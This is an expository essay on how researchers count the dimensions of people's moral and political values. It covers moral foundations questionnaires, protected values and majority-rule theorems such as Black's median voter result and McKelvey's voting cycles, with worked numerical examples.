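CFI and RMSEA disagree here because answers to the questions were only weakly correlated. The published figures imply that the baseline model had an RMSEA of about 0.133, which left little misfit for factors to remove. In these data, even a five-factor model with an RMSEA of 0.05 would have had a CFI of only about 0.87. The low CFIs are therefore weaker evidence against five factors than they seem, though they reflect how weakly people's answers correlate.

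### Seven foundations and a habit of agreeing

To find a better model, Zakharin and Bates added factors step by step on one half of their sample and checked each step on the other half. They started from the five foundations plus two factors for the question formats, since people may answer "how relevant" questions differently from "do you agree" questions.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | CFI, first half | CFI, second half |
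|---|---|---|---|
| Five foundations, two question formats | 130 | 0.843 | 0.828 |
| Individualising and binding factors added | 161 | 0.901 | 0.883 |
| Two more foundations added | 172 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| A left-right "tilt" added | 202 | 0.950 | 0.936 |
| A general factor added | 232 | 0.963 | 0.956 |

The extra foundations came from splitting old ones. Loyalty to country separated from loyalty to family and community. Sanctity, which covers chastity and God's approval, separated from purity, which covers disgusting or unnatural acts. People who score high on the tilt factor tend to score higher on care and fairness and lower on authority and patriotism, so it is a left-right axis inside the moral questionnaire. The general factor raises the answers to all 30 questions. It may represent how strongly a person feels about morality, or just a habit of agreeing. The data can't separate these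 explanations because a high answer always counts towards a foundation.

The model also fitted best in four other samples, which brought the total to 11,496 people. The only non-Western sample was of 452 Chinese students. In that sample, the model's CFI was 0.932, just below the standard, and the plain five-factor model's was 0.607.

These checks are less demanding than Marble and Tyler's test on hidden answers, because the researchers re-estimated the model's parameters in each sample. The same structure improved the fit each time, but the checks do not test whether it would help predict answers the model had not seen. Although the result is known as a seven-foundation model, it has 13 factors. The two new foundations raised the CFI by less than 0.02 in each half. The broad factors, which affect many questions, account for more of the improvement, but they also use many more parameters.

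### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues replaced the questionnaire in 2023. They split fairness into equality and proportionality, because people who want everyone to have the same and people who want rewards to match effort both consider themselves fair. One equality item is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and one proportionality item is "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money".

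They gave 50 candidate questions to 3,902 people in 19 countries, dropped 14 that also loaded on other factors, and kept six for each of six foundations. With all countries pooled, a six-factor model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.979. This overstates the fit, because they chose the questions using the same answers. When they required the questions to group the same way in every country, and each question to load on only one factor, the CFI was 0.896.

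Some of the factors are also narrower than their names suggest. Three of the six equality questions are slightly different wordings of whether people should have the same amount of money. These three load on the factor at 0.81 to 0.88, while the other three load at 0.38 to 0.54. The purity factor depends mostly on two questions about chastity and virginity. A question about treating the body as a temple fits the authority factor better.

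A study of the older questionnaire shows that wording matters. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a 20-question Dutch version to 1,496 students in Ghent. The five-factor model failed to converge (the program could not settle on a solution) because the fairness and purity factors were too highly correlated. A three-factor model ran but fit poorly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.72.

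For each foundation, they also report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a set of questions works as a scale. With k questions whose average correlation is r,

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The five alphas lay between 0.41 and 0.53. With four questions per foundation, that corresponds to average correlations of about 0.15 to 0.22. In the Belgian Vote Test, pairs of policy statements correlated at about 0.15, regardless of subject. Questions meant to measure a single moral value were therefore hardly more correlated with each other than policy statements on any mix of subjects. The comparison is rough, since the policy figure ignores the direction of the correlation and corrects for yes-or-no answers, both of which make it larger.

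Items on the same scale correlate much more strongly in the revised questionnaire. In a mostly American sample, its alphas of 0.78 to 0.89 imply average correlations between these items of about 0.37 to 0.57. Part of the increase must come from asking nearly the same thing several times.

The students in Ghent also answered another questionnaire based on the same five foundations. It asked how much money they would want to do things such as kick a dog in the head. The options ranged from nothing to a million euros, plus "never for any amount of money". This time five factors fitted acceptably, with a CFI of 0.94, but one factor reached 0.90. Students who refused to violate one principle for money mostly refused to violate the others. Depending on the questionnaire, the same people can appear to have five separate values or something close to one, even when the underlying theory is the same.

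### Measuring the same thing in every country

If moral foundations are universal, the questionnaire should have measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Write the expected answer to a question as

answer = τ + λ·F

where F is the person's score on the foundation, λ is the loading and τ is the answer of someone with a score of zero. The weakest form of invariance requires the same questions to belong to the same factors in every group. A stronger form also requires equal λ, so that a higher score changes the answer by the same amount everywhere. To compare countries' averages, τ has to be equal as well. Otherwise one country may score higher only because a question sounds more natural there.

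The temple question's relationship to the purity foundation varied more between countries than that of any other purity question. For purity as a whole, about 40 percent of the τ values differed in some country, well above the 25 percent that researchers usually tolerate, and Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing countries on purity. The other five foundations were either just within the limit or well below it.

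The original questionnaire did worse. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review of personality tests, the five-factor model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries, and evidence for it outside the West is limited. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from 30 societies. But they used only the relevance questions, which avoids any mismatch between the two question formats. They also compared Western with non-Western societies as two blocks, which can hide differences within each block.

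The division into individualising and binding values replicates less consistently across countries than the separate foundations do. Atari and colleagues looked for broader groupings among the six foundation scores and found only one in 16 of their 19 countries. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality separated from the rest, as they do in the United States. In Peru, equality grouped with purity. Samples of about 205 people are small for this purpose, and a tendency to give high ratings could also make all six scores correlate.

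A larger study in Ghana had similar results. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers to the revised questionnaire. Six factors fitted well, with a CFI of 0.980, but a single factor fitted nearly as well, at 0.956. The individualising and binding factors were practically the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Only equality was distinct. Musa and colleagues plan to compare six foundations with seven, and to test the two broader factors, on about 1,200 people in Germany. They published the plan before collecting the data, so they cannot choose the cut-offs to suit the result.

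### Axes between countries and axes between people

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel have a well-known map of the world's values with two axes. It uses data from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in around a hundred countries similar questions. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and trust. Each point on the map is a country's average.

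An axis that separates countries need not separate the people within them. Suppose four people in each of three countries rate the importance of religion and their pride in their country from 1 to 9:

| Country | Religion and pride, person by person | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Northland | 1 and 1, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Midland | 4 and 4, 4 and 6, 6 and 4, 6 and 6 | 5 and 5 |
| Southland | 7 and 7, 7 and 9, 9 and 7, 9 and 9 | 8 and 8 |

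The country averages lie exactly on a straight line, so one axis describes them. Within each country, religion and pride are unrelated, so describing a person takes two numbers. A researcher who pooled all twelve people would find a correlation of 0.86 and might conclude that religious people are more patriotic, but that isn't true within any of the three countries.

Atari and colleagues' data have a similar pattern. Within countries, people's scores on equality and proportionality correlate at only 0.21 on average, but across the 19 country averages the correlation is about 0.86, or 0.78 without Japan, which is an outlier. Some of the higher correlation across countries may come from differences in how people use rating scales. Japan has the lowest average on five of the six foundations and Egypt the highest on five, which could reflect how readily people choose high ratings as well as differences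 in morality.

So the Inglehart-Welzel map can be a good guide to how Sweden differs from Egypt but a poor guide to how Swedes differ from one another. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* urges researchers to look beyond the idea that a country is a culture and to study variation within countries. Anyone combining the values of people in one country needs to know the axes on which those people differ.

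### Harm, cooperation and a circle of values

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think all moral judgment follows one template, in which someone intentionally hurts a vulnerable victim. In their theory, called dyadic morality, people who condemn blasphemy or unusual sex also perceive harm, perhaps to children, to society or to the soul. They therefore treat purity as a kind of perceived harm rather than a separate foundation.

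Even if everyone shares this template, their disagreements could easily have several dimensions. On Gray's account, people disagree because they make different assumptions about who is vulnerable, for instance the environment, marginalised groups, the police or God. Landy and Bartels (2018) also studied how people understand morality, by asking how likely someone who had committed one kind of violation was to commit another. The resulting map shows which wrongs seem alike to people, not which people hold similar values.

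Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation starts from the problems people solve by working together. He has also tested it against descriptions of 60 societies. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, list the theory's seven values: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Curry's questionnaire uses the same two formats as the one for moral foundations, but his seven values differ from the seven that Zakharin and Bates found. He includes bravery and property, for which the foundations questionnaires have no scale, and has no separate value for purity, which he does not regard as a distinct moral domain.

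Shalom Schwartz studies values in a wider sense that includes ambition and pleasure. He arranges ten of them in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. The circle has two axes: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus concern for others.

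A circle shows how ten values can have only two dimensions. If x and y are a person's positions on the two axes, the importance of a value at angle θ is

x·cos θ + y·sin θ

When x and y are unrelated and equally spread, two values correlate at the cosine of the angle between them. Values a quarter of the circle apart would correlate at 0, and opposites at −1. If there are ten evenly spaced values, neighbours would correlate at 0.81. Real answers are much noisier. Some people also rate every value as important, so researchers commonly subtract each person's average rating before the analysis. This removes a general factor, like the one Zakharin and Bates kept in their model, that would otherwise count as a further dimension.

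### Rival counts and levels of one hierarchy

Many of these numbers are compatible, because broad factors can contain narrower ones. Whether a broad factor is worth splitting depends on how strongly its parts correlate. If two equally spread scores correlate at r, their average accounts for (1 + r)/2 of their combined variation and their difference accounts for the other (1 − r)/2. In Ghana, individualising and binding values correlated at 0.97, so their difference accounted for 1.5 percent and one score would do almost as well as two. Equality and proportionality correlate at 0.21 in a typical country, so their difference accounts for about 40 percent, and combining them into one "fairness" score would lose a real disagreement.

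Models with five, six and seven foundations therefore mostly describe the same structure at different levels of detail. In some countries, individualising and binding values sit above the foundations, and a general factor sits above those. The levels don't fit together perfectly, but the disagreements are about where to draw boundaries. For example, Zakharin and Bates moved a question about obeying a commanding officer from authority to loyalty to country, and one about the roles of men and women from authority to sanctity.

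Schwartz's two axes probably overlap with the two broad groups of foundations. Care resembles his concern for others, and authority resembles conservation. His other two poles concern ambition and novelty, which moral questionnaires hardly cover. Curry's list competes more directly with the foundations, because it divides morality differently and omits some of it. A good way to compare the two would be to give the same people both questionnaires and test how well each predicts answers held back from the analysis. Gray and Schein disagree with Haidt about how the mind makes moral judgments, so their "one" is not a rival count of axes.

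Within one country, between two and seven scores describe people's answers to these moral questionnaires reasonably well, but the evidence doesn't establish one correct number, which depends on the country and how much detail one wants. This range is not clearly lower than the three to six factors in Belgian policy opinions.

### From values to policies

A short list of values would still be useful if it predicted which policies people want. Moral foundations are somewhat related to political position. Atari and colleagues found that, with the other foundations held constant, people who scored one point higher on equality, out of a range of four, were 0.57 points further left on a ten-point left-right scale, and people who scored one point higher on authority were 0.55 points further right. They also cite evidence that the original questionnaire predicts opinions on "culture war" issues better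 than ideology, age, gender and religious attendance do alone.

Some of this prediction is circular. Someone who agrees that everyone should have the same income has already revealed much of their view of taxes. Influence may also run from politics to morality. Zakharin and Bates describe an experiment in which adding party cues to the moral questions changed people's answers, and a review that found almost no correlation between foundations and political orientation in Black samples. They also mention research suggesting that foundations are unstable over time and reflect political attitudes more than they cause them. A reply on the website of Haidt's book The Righteous Mind objects that such research used only two questions per foundation, so measurement error could make even a stable value look unstable. The reply gives 20 questions as the shortest acceptable version, but De Buck and Pauwels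 used a version of that length and advise other researchers not to use it.

General moral values predict behaviour only weakly. Van den Berg and colleagues found that in earlier studies, correlations between these values and particular moral acts rarely exceeded 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to 4 to 9 percent of the variation. If values predicted policy opinions equally well, they would let us correctly guess a person's side on an evenly divided yes-or-no question 56 to 60 percent of the time. The single political axis in Lauderdale and colleagues' survey would give 62 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because opinions may follow values more closely than actions do, since holding an opinion requires no effort or sacrifice.

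Belgian policy answers suggest a limit on how much any four values could explain. If every opinion were a weighted sum of four values plus something specific to the issue, the values would appear as four shared factors in the policy answers. The best four factors in the two popular tests explained only about 32 percent of the variation. As long as the effects of values are additive, no four values could explain much more, regardless of which moral questionnaire measured them.

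Values might matter more than this if they affect opinions differently from person to person. Concern for the poor can lead one voter to support a higher minimum wage and another to oppose it, so across the population the value seems to have no effect. People also weigh the same values differently in different situations. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty and refuses a friend a permit, but who would save that friend from drowning rather than toss a coin to choose between the friend and a stranger.

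Germany's debate over its basic income support for the unemployed raises the same difficulty. Musa and colleagues see it as a conflict between equality and proportionality. Many people hold both values, and their scores don't show which reform they would accept. A researcher would also have to know what they believe about the unemployed and the labour market, or ask them about the reform.

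## What a count of dimensions leaves out

If researchers settled these disputes and found that a country's disagreements about values had exactly two axes, a government that wanted to combine its citizens' values would still lack much of the information it needed. It would learn nothing from the axes about the values everybody holds, and little about which disagreements matter most, how strongly each person feels, or what people would refuse to give up no matter what they were offered.

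### Values that everybody shares

Statistical methods find axes in the differences between people's answers, so a question on which everyone agrees can't affect the count. Suppose five people rate their agreement with two statements from 0 to 10:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The police should never torture suspects | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
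| The minimum wage should rise | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The answers on the minimum wage have a variance of 8, and those on torture have a variance of 0. An analysis would find one axis, the minimum wage, which accounts for all the variation. If all five people had answered 0 on torture instead, the variance would still be 0 and the axis would be the same. A country where everyone opposes torture could have the same map as one where everyone approves of it.

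The voting formula can represent shared opinions. If a question has β = 0 and α = 2.5, everybody answers yes with probability Φ(2.5), or about 99 percent. But researchers often discard such questions because they don't help to tell people apart. Poole and Rosenthal left out nearly unanimous votes, and the designers of the Belgian Vote Test kept only statements that divided the parties. Because the resulting map omits shared opinions, someone using it to look for a compromise could find an acceptable minimum wage without noticing that the same package of laws allowed torture.

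Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared values in 60 societies from all over the world. Curry's theory of morality as cooperation predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour. To test this, the researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from anthropologists' descriptions of these societies. They recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, which gave 962 judgments:

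| Behaviour | Judged good | Judged bad | Societies where it was judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 1 | 90% |
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 15% |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign of dominance. In seven other passages, the Chuuk approved of respect for property. The low figures in the last column mostly reflect missing information, because the researchers found more of the seven values in societies that anthropologists had written more about.

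The agreement is striking, but coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Anthropologists also usually describe a society's norms without counting the people who reject them, so the survey couldn't measure disagreement within a society. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies by having a computer count words linked to each value, and again found most of the seven values in most societies. Word counts are good evidence that a value comes up in many societies, but weak evidence of how many people hold it.

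*Current Anthropology* published the 60-society survey with critical comments. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that some utilitarians deny that family has special moral weight, and that anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and his co-authors replied that such people are outliers. Bloom also thought the list was too short, since people everywhere probably object to an unprovoked punch in the face.

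Another comment, by Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, shows that people who agree on a value may still disagree about how to apply it. They describe an experiment in which two players had to share their earnings after one had done three times as much work as the other. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. The survey is therefore good evidence that people nearly everywhere recognise these seven considerations, but not that they would agree on a decision.

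### How much is at stake on each axis

The share of answers that an axis explains doesn't measure how much the axis matters. In Poole and Rosenthal's analysis, a vote on a major civil rights bill counts the same as a vote on a motion to restore a train service in Montana. Their second axis added about three percentage points of accuracy, yet it was the one that divided the Senate over the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed segregation in public places and discrimination in employment.

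A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a legislature holds 1,000 votes, 30 of them on civil rights. A second axis raises accuracy on those 30 from 60 to 95 percent and does nothing for the other 970. Its overall contribution is

(30/1,000) × 35 = 1.05

or about one percentage point. An analyst who dropped every axis that added less than two points would lose the one that separated supporters of segregation from its opponents.

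One could give important votes more weight, but one can't tell from the votes which ones are important. Someone has to decide whether to measure importance by the money involved, the number of people affected or the seriousness of the harm. That choice is also a moral judgment, and people may disagree about it as much as about the bills. Legislators' priorities are an imperfect guide too. In 1964, many of the Black southerners with most to gain from the Civil Rights Act could not vote in the elections for the senators who decided on it.

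### How much each person cares

People can also agree on the ideal policy and disagree about which departures from it are worst. The simplest way to represent this is to give each person a weight for each axis. With γ for the person's ideal point and ζ for an option, as before, the squared distance in two dimensions becomes

d² = w₁(γ₁ − ζ₁)² + w₂(γ₂ − ζ₂)²

When the weights are equal, the options a person likes equally well form a circle around the ideal point, as in Poole and Rosenthal's model. Unequal weights turn the circle into an ellipse.

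Imagine that Gita and Hugo have the same ideal point on two axes, money and private life. Party A is 3 units away from them on money and 1 unit away on private life. Party B is 1 unit away on money and 2 on private life. Gita gives both axes a weight of 1, while Hugo gives private life a weight of 4:

| | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1 + 4 = 5 | B |
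| Hugo | 9 + 4 = 13 | 1 + 16 = 17 | A |

They choose different parties, although they would write the same manifesto. Hugo would switch to B if his weight on private life fell below 8/3.

If everyone had Hugo's weights, a researcher could draw the private-life axis twice as long and go back to ordinary distances. But when people's weights differ, no single rescaling of the map works for everyone, so the model needs four numbers per person instead of two.

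Even these weights may not show how much a person cares overall. If we multiplied both of Hugo's weights by 100, he would rank the parties exactly as before. In a model that includes random error, his votes would follow distance more closely, but they would also do so if he made fewer errors, so we can't tell the two apart from votes alone.

Much of the moral disagreement between societies may come from giving the same values different weights. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value, but they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family before the group and others the group before family. In another of the published comments, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi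 held that a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. If asked only whether family and justice were good, both would have given the same answer.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say that nothing could compensate for the loss of a certain value. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) examines absolute values that people resist trading off against others, especially economic ones. For example, someone may believe that no benefit could justify felling an old-growth forest. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) uses "sacred values" for those that a moral community treats as infinitely important and considers wrong even to compare with ordinary goods.

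Suppose Hugo won't accept any departure from his position on private life, whatever he gains on money. No finite weight can represent this refusal. His weight on private life must exceed 10,000 for him to give up 10 units on money to avoid a departure of 0.1 on private life, and it must exceed a million for him to give up 100 units. An infinite weight would cover every case, but his views on money would then count only when two options were equally good on private life.

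*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) explains that infinite weights make averaging impossible. If 999 people would each pay $10 to save a forest and one person gives it infinite value, the average is infinite. If someone else gives infinite value to the hospital that would replace the forest, both averages are infinite and can't settle the matter.

A map of outcomes also leaves out who causes an outcome. Baron and Leshner asked people how many child deaths from a vaccine they would accept in a hypothetical programme that would prevent 1,000 children from dying in an epidemic. Across eight questions of this kind, people with more protected values tended to accept less harm from acting, even to prevent greater harm. A hundred deaths from the vaccine and a hundred from the disease would be at the same point on a map of outcomes, but many people judge them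 differently.

Tetlock and his co-authors found that people may object even to thinking about a trade-off. They asked 228 people to judge a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. When the manager saved the boy, outrage on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 1.51 if he had decided quickly and 3.43 if he had thought for a long time. It averaged 5.71 when he thought for a long time and chose the other needs. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, people preferred a manager who took his time.

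Communities also differ over what they hold sacred. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about paying for things such as human organs, votes and adoption rights. The idea outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians, although the sample included only 12 libertarians.

### Whether refusals soften

Baron and Leshner tested whether people who say "never" just haven't thought of the hard cases. They asked 50 students about 13 acts, including felling all the trees in an old-growth forest and using child labour to make clothes. In 57 percent of answers, the students said that no benefit could make the act acceptable. When the interviewer asked them to try to think of such a benefit, they could do so for about half of these acts, but only about a tenth of the refusals changed.

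A later experiment found a larger effect. Some participants tried to think of justifying benefits for half of the items and then answered all the questions again. Refusals fell from 48 to 34 percent on the items they had thought about, and stayed at about 46 percent on the rest.

People also softened their refusals when the risk was low. Baron and Leshner described a genetically engineered wheat that would bring benefits but might cause harm, such as wiping out a wild plant. In some cases participants said they would accept the wheat only if there were no harm, or not even then. Yet they approved it in 43 percent of these cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in 8 percent. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

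How a choice is described can have a similar effect. According to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), people often accept a violation of a sacred value if someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

These findings make it unwise to take every refusal literally, but many refusals remained. Even with the best odds, participants who had ruled out harm from the wheat still withheld approval in more than half the cases. Those who approved may have treated one in ten million as zero, in which case their approval would not reveal an exchange rate. The prompts were also one-sided, because participants were asked for benefits that would justify an act and never for further reasons to refuse it.

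Other studies found firmer refusals. Econlib, an economics website, describes one in which Tetlock tried to answer people's objections to markets in organs and babies, for instance by supposing that the poor would receive vouchers. About 60 percent still opposed the markets. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that changes in wording affected the choices of people with few protected values but not of those with strong ones. Refusals therefore seem to include both overstatements and real limits, and only further questions can show which kind a person has given.

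### What a survey would have to ask

Suppose a government is considering a dam that would lower electricity bills but might wipe out a species of fish. Asking people how much they support the dam would help place them on a map of value disagreements. To combine their values, the government would also need to ask about things nearly everyone may want, such as a warning to people downstream before the dam releases water. It should report the average answer to such questions as well as the differences between people.

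It would then need to know how large a fall in bills would make up for a given risk to the fish. A rating of nature's importance from 1 to 9 would not reveal this because, as Baron and Leshner point out, such ratings have no clear implications for how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Asking people directly for a price also has problems. Lim and Baron note that many people refuse to name any sum they would accept for a loss, and Tetlock's hospital experiment suggests that some would find the question itself offensive.

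Baron and Leshner suggest asking about small amounts of harm first and using the answers to work out the exchange rate for larger amounts. They don't know whether respondents would accept the result. Someone who tolerates a one-in-a-million risk to the fish might still reject any larger one, so the survey should test some larger risks directly. It should also ask whether people mind the loss more if the dam causes it than if the government merely fails to prevent it.

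If a person still refuses after considering such cases, the survey should record a refusal rather than a very large price. *The heterogeneity of human value types*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that an AI is more likely to act as people would want if it knows which values they will trade. Standard utility theory misses this distinction because it treats a Muslim's taboo against pork and a taste for one flavour of jelly bean as the same kind of thing.

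Comparing how strongly different people feel is harder. Prices give more influence to the rich, who can offer more for something they care about only slightly. The government could instead give everyone 100 points to divide among the issues, which would reveal each person's priorities without favouring the rich. But someone whose home the dam would flood would get the same 100 points as someone it would save a few dollars a year.

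## Whether majority rule needs a single dimension

Majority voting doesn't require comparing how strongly people feel, because each person only chooses between two options and every vote counts the same. When people disagree along a single dimension, there is normally an option that no majority wants to replace, but with two dimensions such an option almost never exists, at least in theory.

### The voter in the middle

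Five villagers are voting on how much to spend on their library. In thousands of dollars a year, they would like to spend 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90. Their preferences are single-peaked, so each of them likes a sum less the further it lies from their own on either side. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that the median voter's choice, here 40, beats every alternative:

1. Take any higher sum, such as 60. The villagers who want 10, 20 and 40 all prefer 40 to 60, and they are three of the five.
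2. Take any lower sum, such as 30. The villagers who want 40, 70 and 90 all prefer 40 to 30, and they are also three of the five.
3. Every other sum is either higher or lower than 40, so 40 beats them all.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who described majority cycles in 1785. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) also proves that single-peaked preferences on a line rule out cycles among the remaining options. With an even number of voters there may be no single winner, but no majority prefers an option outside the range between the two middle voters' ideal points to one inside it.

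Majority rule can produce a cycle even on a single dimension if some voters' preferences have more than one peak. For example, a parent who will use the local state school only if it is excellent might want high spending most, low spending next (since she would then pay for a private school) and medium spending least. Suppose a second voter ranks medium first, then high, then low, and a third ranks low first, then medium, then high. High then beats low, low beats medium and medium beats high, although the voters disagree only about how much to spend.

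Choosing the median also gives nobody a reason to lie. The villager who wants 70 would like a higher result than 40, but claiming to want 900 leaves the median at 40, and claiming to want 30 lowers it to 30. If the village used the average instead, that villager could get exactly 70 by claiming to want 190.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules with this property that choose a point on the line from people's reported best points, treat everybody alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains, each of them takes the median of the n reported best points and n − 1 fixed values:

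result = median(p₁, …, pₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The village needs four fixed values. If two are set at the lowest possible sum and two at the highest, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. If all four are 30, spending stays at 30 unless all five villagers want more or all five want less. These rules also resist groups who agree to lie together. But the guarantee holds only if the line is fixed in advance, because otherwise people could gain by changing which line the rule uses.

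### Three voters and a triangle

Ivo, Jana and Kemal are on a committee that decides both a tax rate and the closing time of bars. They prefer whichever proposal is nearer to their own ideal point, and the three ideal points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. There are three proposals, one on each side:

- P is on the side from Ivo to Jana, 0.3 from Ivo.
- Q is on the side from Jana to Kemal, 0.3 from Jana.
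- R is on the side from Kemal to Ivo, 0.3 from Kemal.

Each proposal is 0.3 from one member and 0.7 from another. The third member is √0.75 from the midpoint of the side, and the proposal is 0.2 along the side from that midpoint, so the distance between the third member and the proposal is √(0.75 + 0.04), or about 0.889.

| | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Distance to R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
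| Ivo | 0.3 | 0.889 | 0.7 | P, R, Q |
| Jana | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.889 | Q, P, R |
| Kemal | 0.889 | 0.7 | 0.3 | R, Q, P |

Ivo and Jana prefer P to R, Ivo and Kemal prefer R to Q, and Jana and Kemal prefer Q to P. Whichever proposal the committee adopts, two of its three members would rather have one of the others.

Every point in the plane loses a majority vote to some other point. This includes the centre of the triangle, which looks like the natural compromise. The centre is 0.577 from each member and beats all three proposals, but the middle of any side is 0.5 from two of the members, so it beats the centre.

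### Plott's symmetry condition

Majority rule can avoid cycles in two dimensions. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when an odd number of voters have a Condorcet winner. If no two voters share an ideal point, one voter's ideal point must be at the winning position, and the other ideal points must form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it.

Five voters would meet this condition if one were at the centre and the others were one unit away to the north, south, east and west. The centre would then beat every other proposal. If the northern voter moves 0.1 units east, however, the centre loses by three votes to two to a proposal 0.05 units east and 0.0025 units south of it, because that proposal is closer to the northern, eastern and southern voters.

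On a line, everyone to the left of the median is directly opposite everyone to the right, so only the numbers have to balance. In a plane, the directions must match exactly too, and there is no reason to expect real people's values to line up this way. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that the known conditions for a stable majority choice fail with even a very modest variety of tastes. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, proved that even with a continuous spread of voters, those pulling in any range of directions must exactly balance those pulling in the opposite range. Schofield and McKelvey (1987), in *Generalized Symmetry Conditions at a Core Point*, extended the symmetry conditions to every voting rule, although a large enough supermajority requirement can avoid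 the problem.

For guaranteeing a majority winner, the important difference is therefore between one dimension and two. Black's theorem doesn't apply to a society whose disagreements have two dimensions, even though two is a small number by any ordinary standard.

### From any point to any other

In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that when voters prefer options closer to their ideal point in a space of two or more dimensions, and there is no Condorcet winner, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) replaces the distance assumption with a weaker one, that people's preferences are continuous and no two people's preferences coincide in any small region. Under these conditions, nearly every point belongs to the same cycle.

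The triangle shows how this works. Start at the centre and make three proposals in turn, with each member voting for whichever option is closer:

| Proposal | Distance from Ivo | Distance from Jana | Distance from Kemal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (start) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | |
| First | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 | Ivo, Jana |
| Second | 1.46 | 0.52 | 1.09 | Jana, Kemal |
| Third | 1.43 | 1.97 | 1.05 | Ivo, Kemal |

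Each proposal wins by two votes to one because it makes two members slightly better off, but it can make the third much worse off, and after three votes all three are worse off than at the start. More votes of this kind can move the committee's choice any distance from the centre. Once it is far enough out, a single vote can bring it back to any point near the centre.

The theorem requires that someone can propose any point, as often as they like, and that people vote for the nearer option without looking ahead. It also requires that policy can move in large jumps. As Miller points out, Norman Schofield showed in 1978 that if policy has to move continuously in two dimensions, it stays more or less within the area where no change would benefit everybody.

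### Whoever orders the votes

A cycle gives power to the person who sets the agenda. Suppose the chair of the committee wants P, and holds one vote between two proposals and a second between the winner and the third. If she puts Q against R first, R wins and then loses to P. A different order would let her get Q or R instead. McKelvey concluded that an agenda can lead to almost any outcome, even one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

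Members who look ahead can defeat this plan. Jana and Kemal both prefer Q to P, so they can see that Q would beat P in the second vote, whereas R would lose. Kemal therefore votes for Q in the first vote, although he prefers R, and Q wins. But a chair who expects this can put P against Q first, and the winner against R. Jana can now see that Q would lose to R, which she likes least, so she votes for P, and P wins as the chair wanted.

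More general models have similar results. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that an agenda setter facing strategic voters has more influence if she can use every type of agenda that ordinary parliamentary procedure permits. Earlier theorists, who thought strategic voting greatly reduced her power, had considered only one type. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) assume that voters look ahead and that the setter can't commit to later proposals but can tailor each one to the policy then in force. They prove that she always gets her favourite outcome if preferences meet a condition that typically holds when there are many possible policies.

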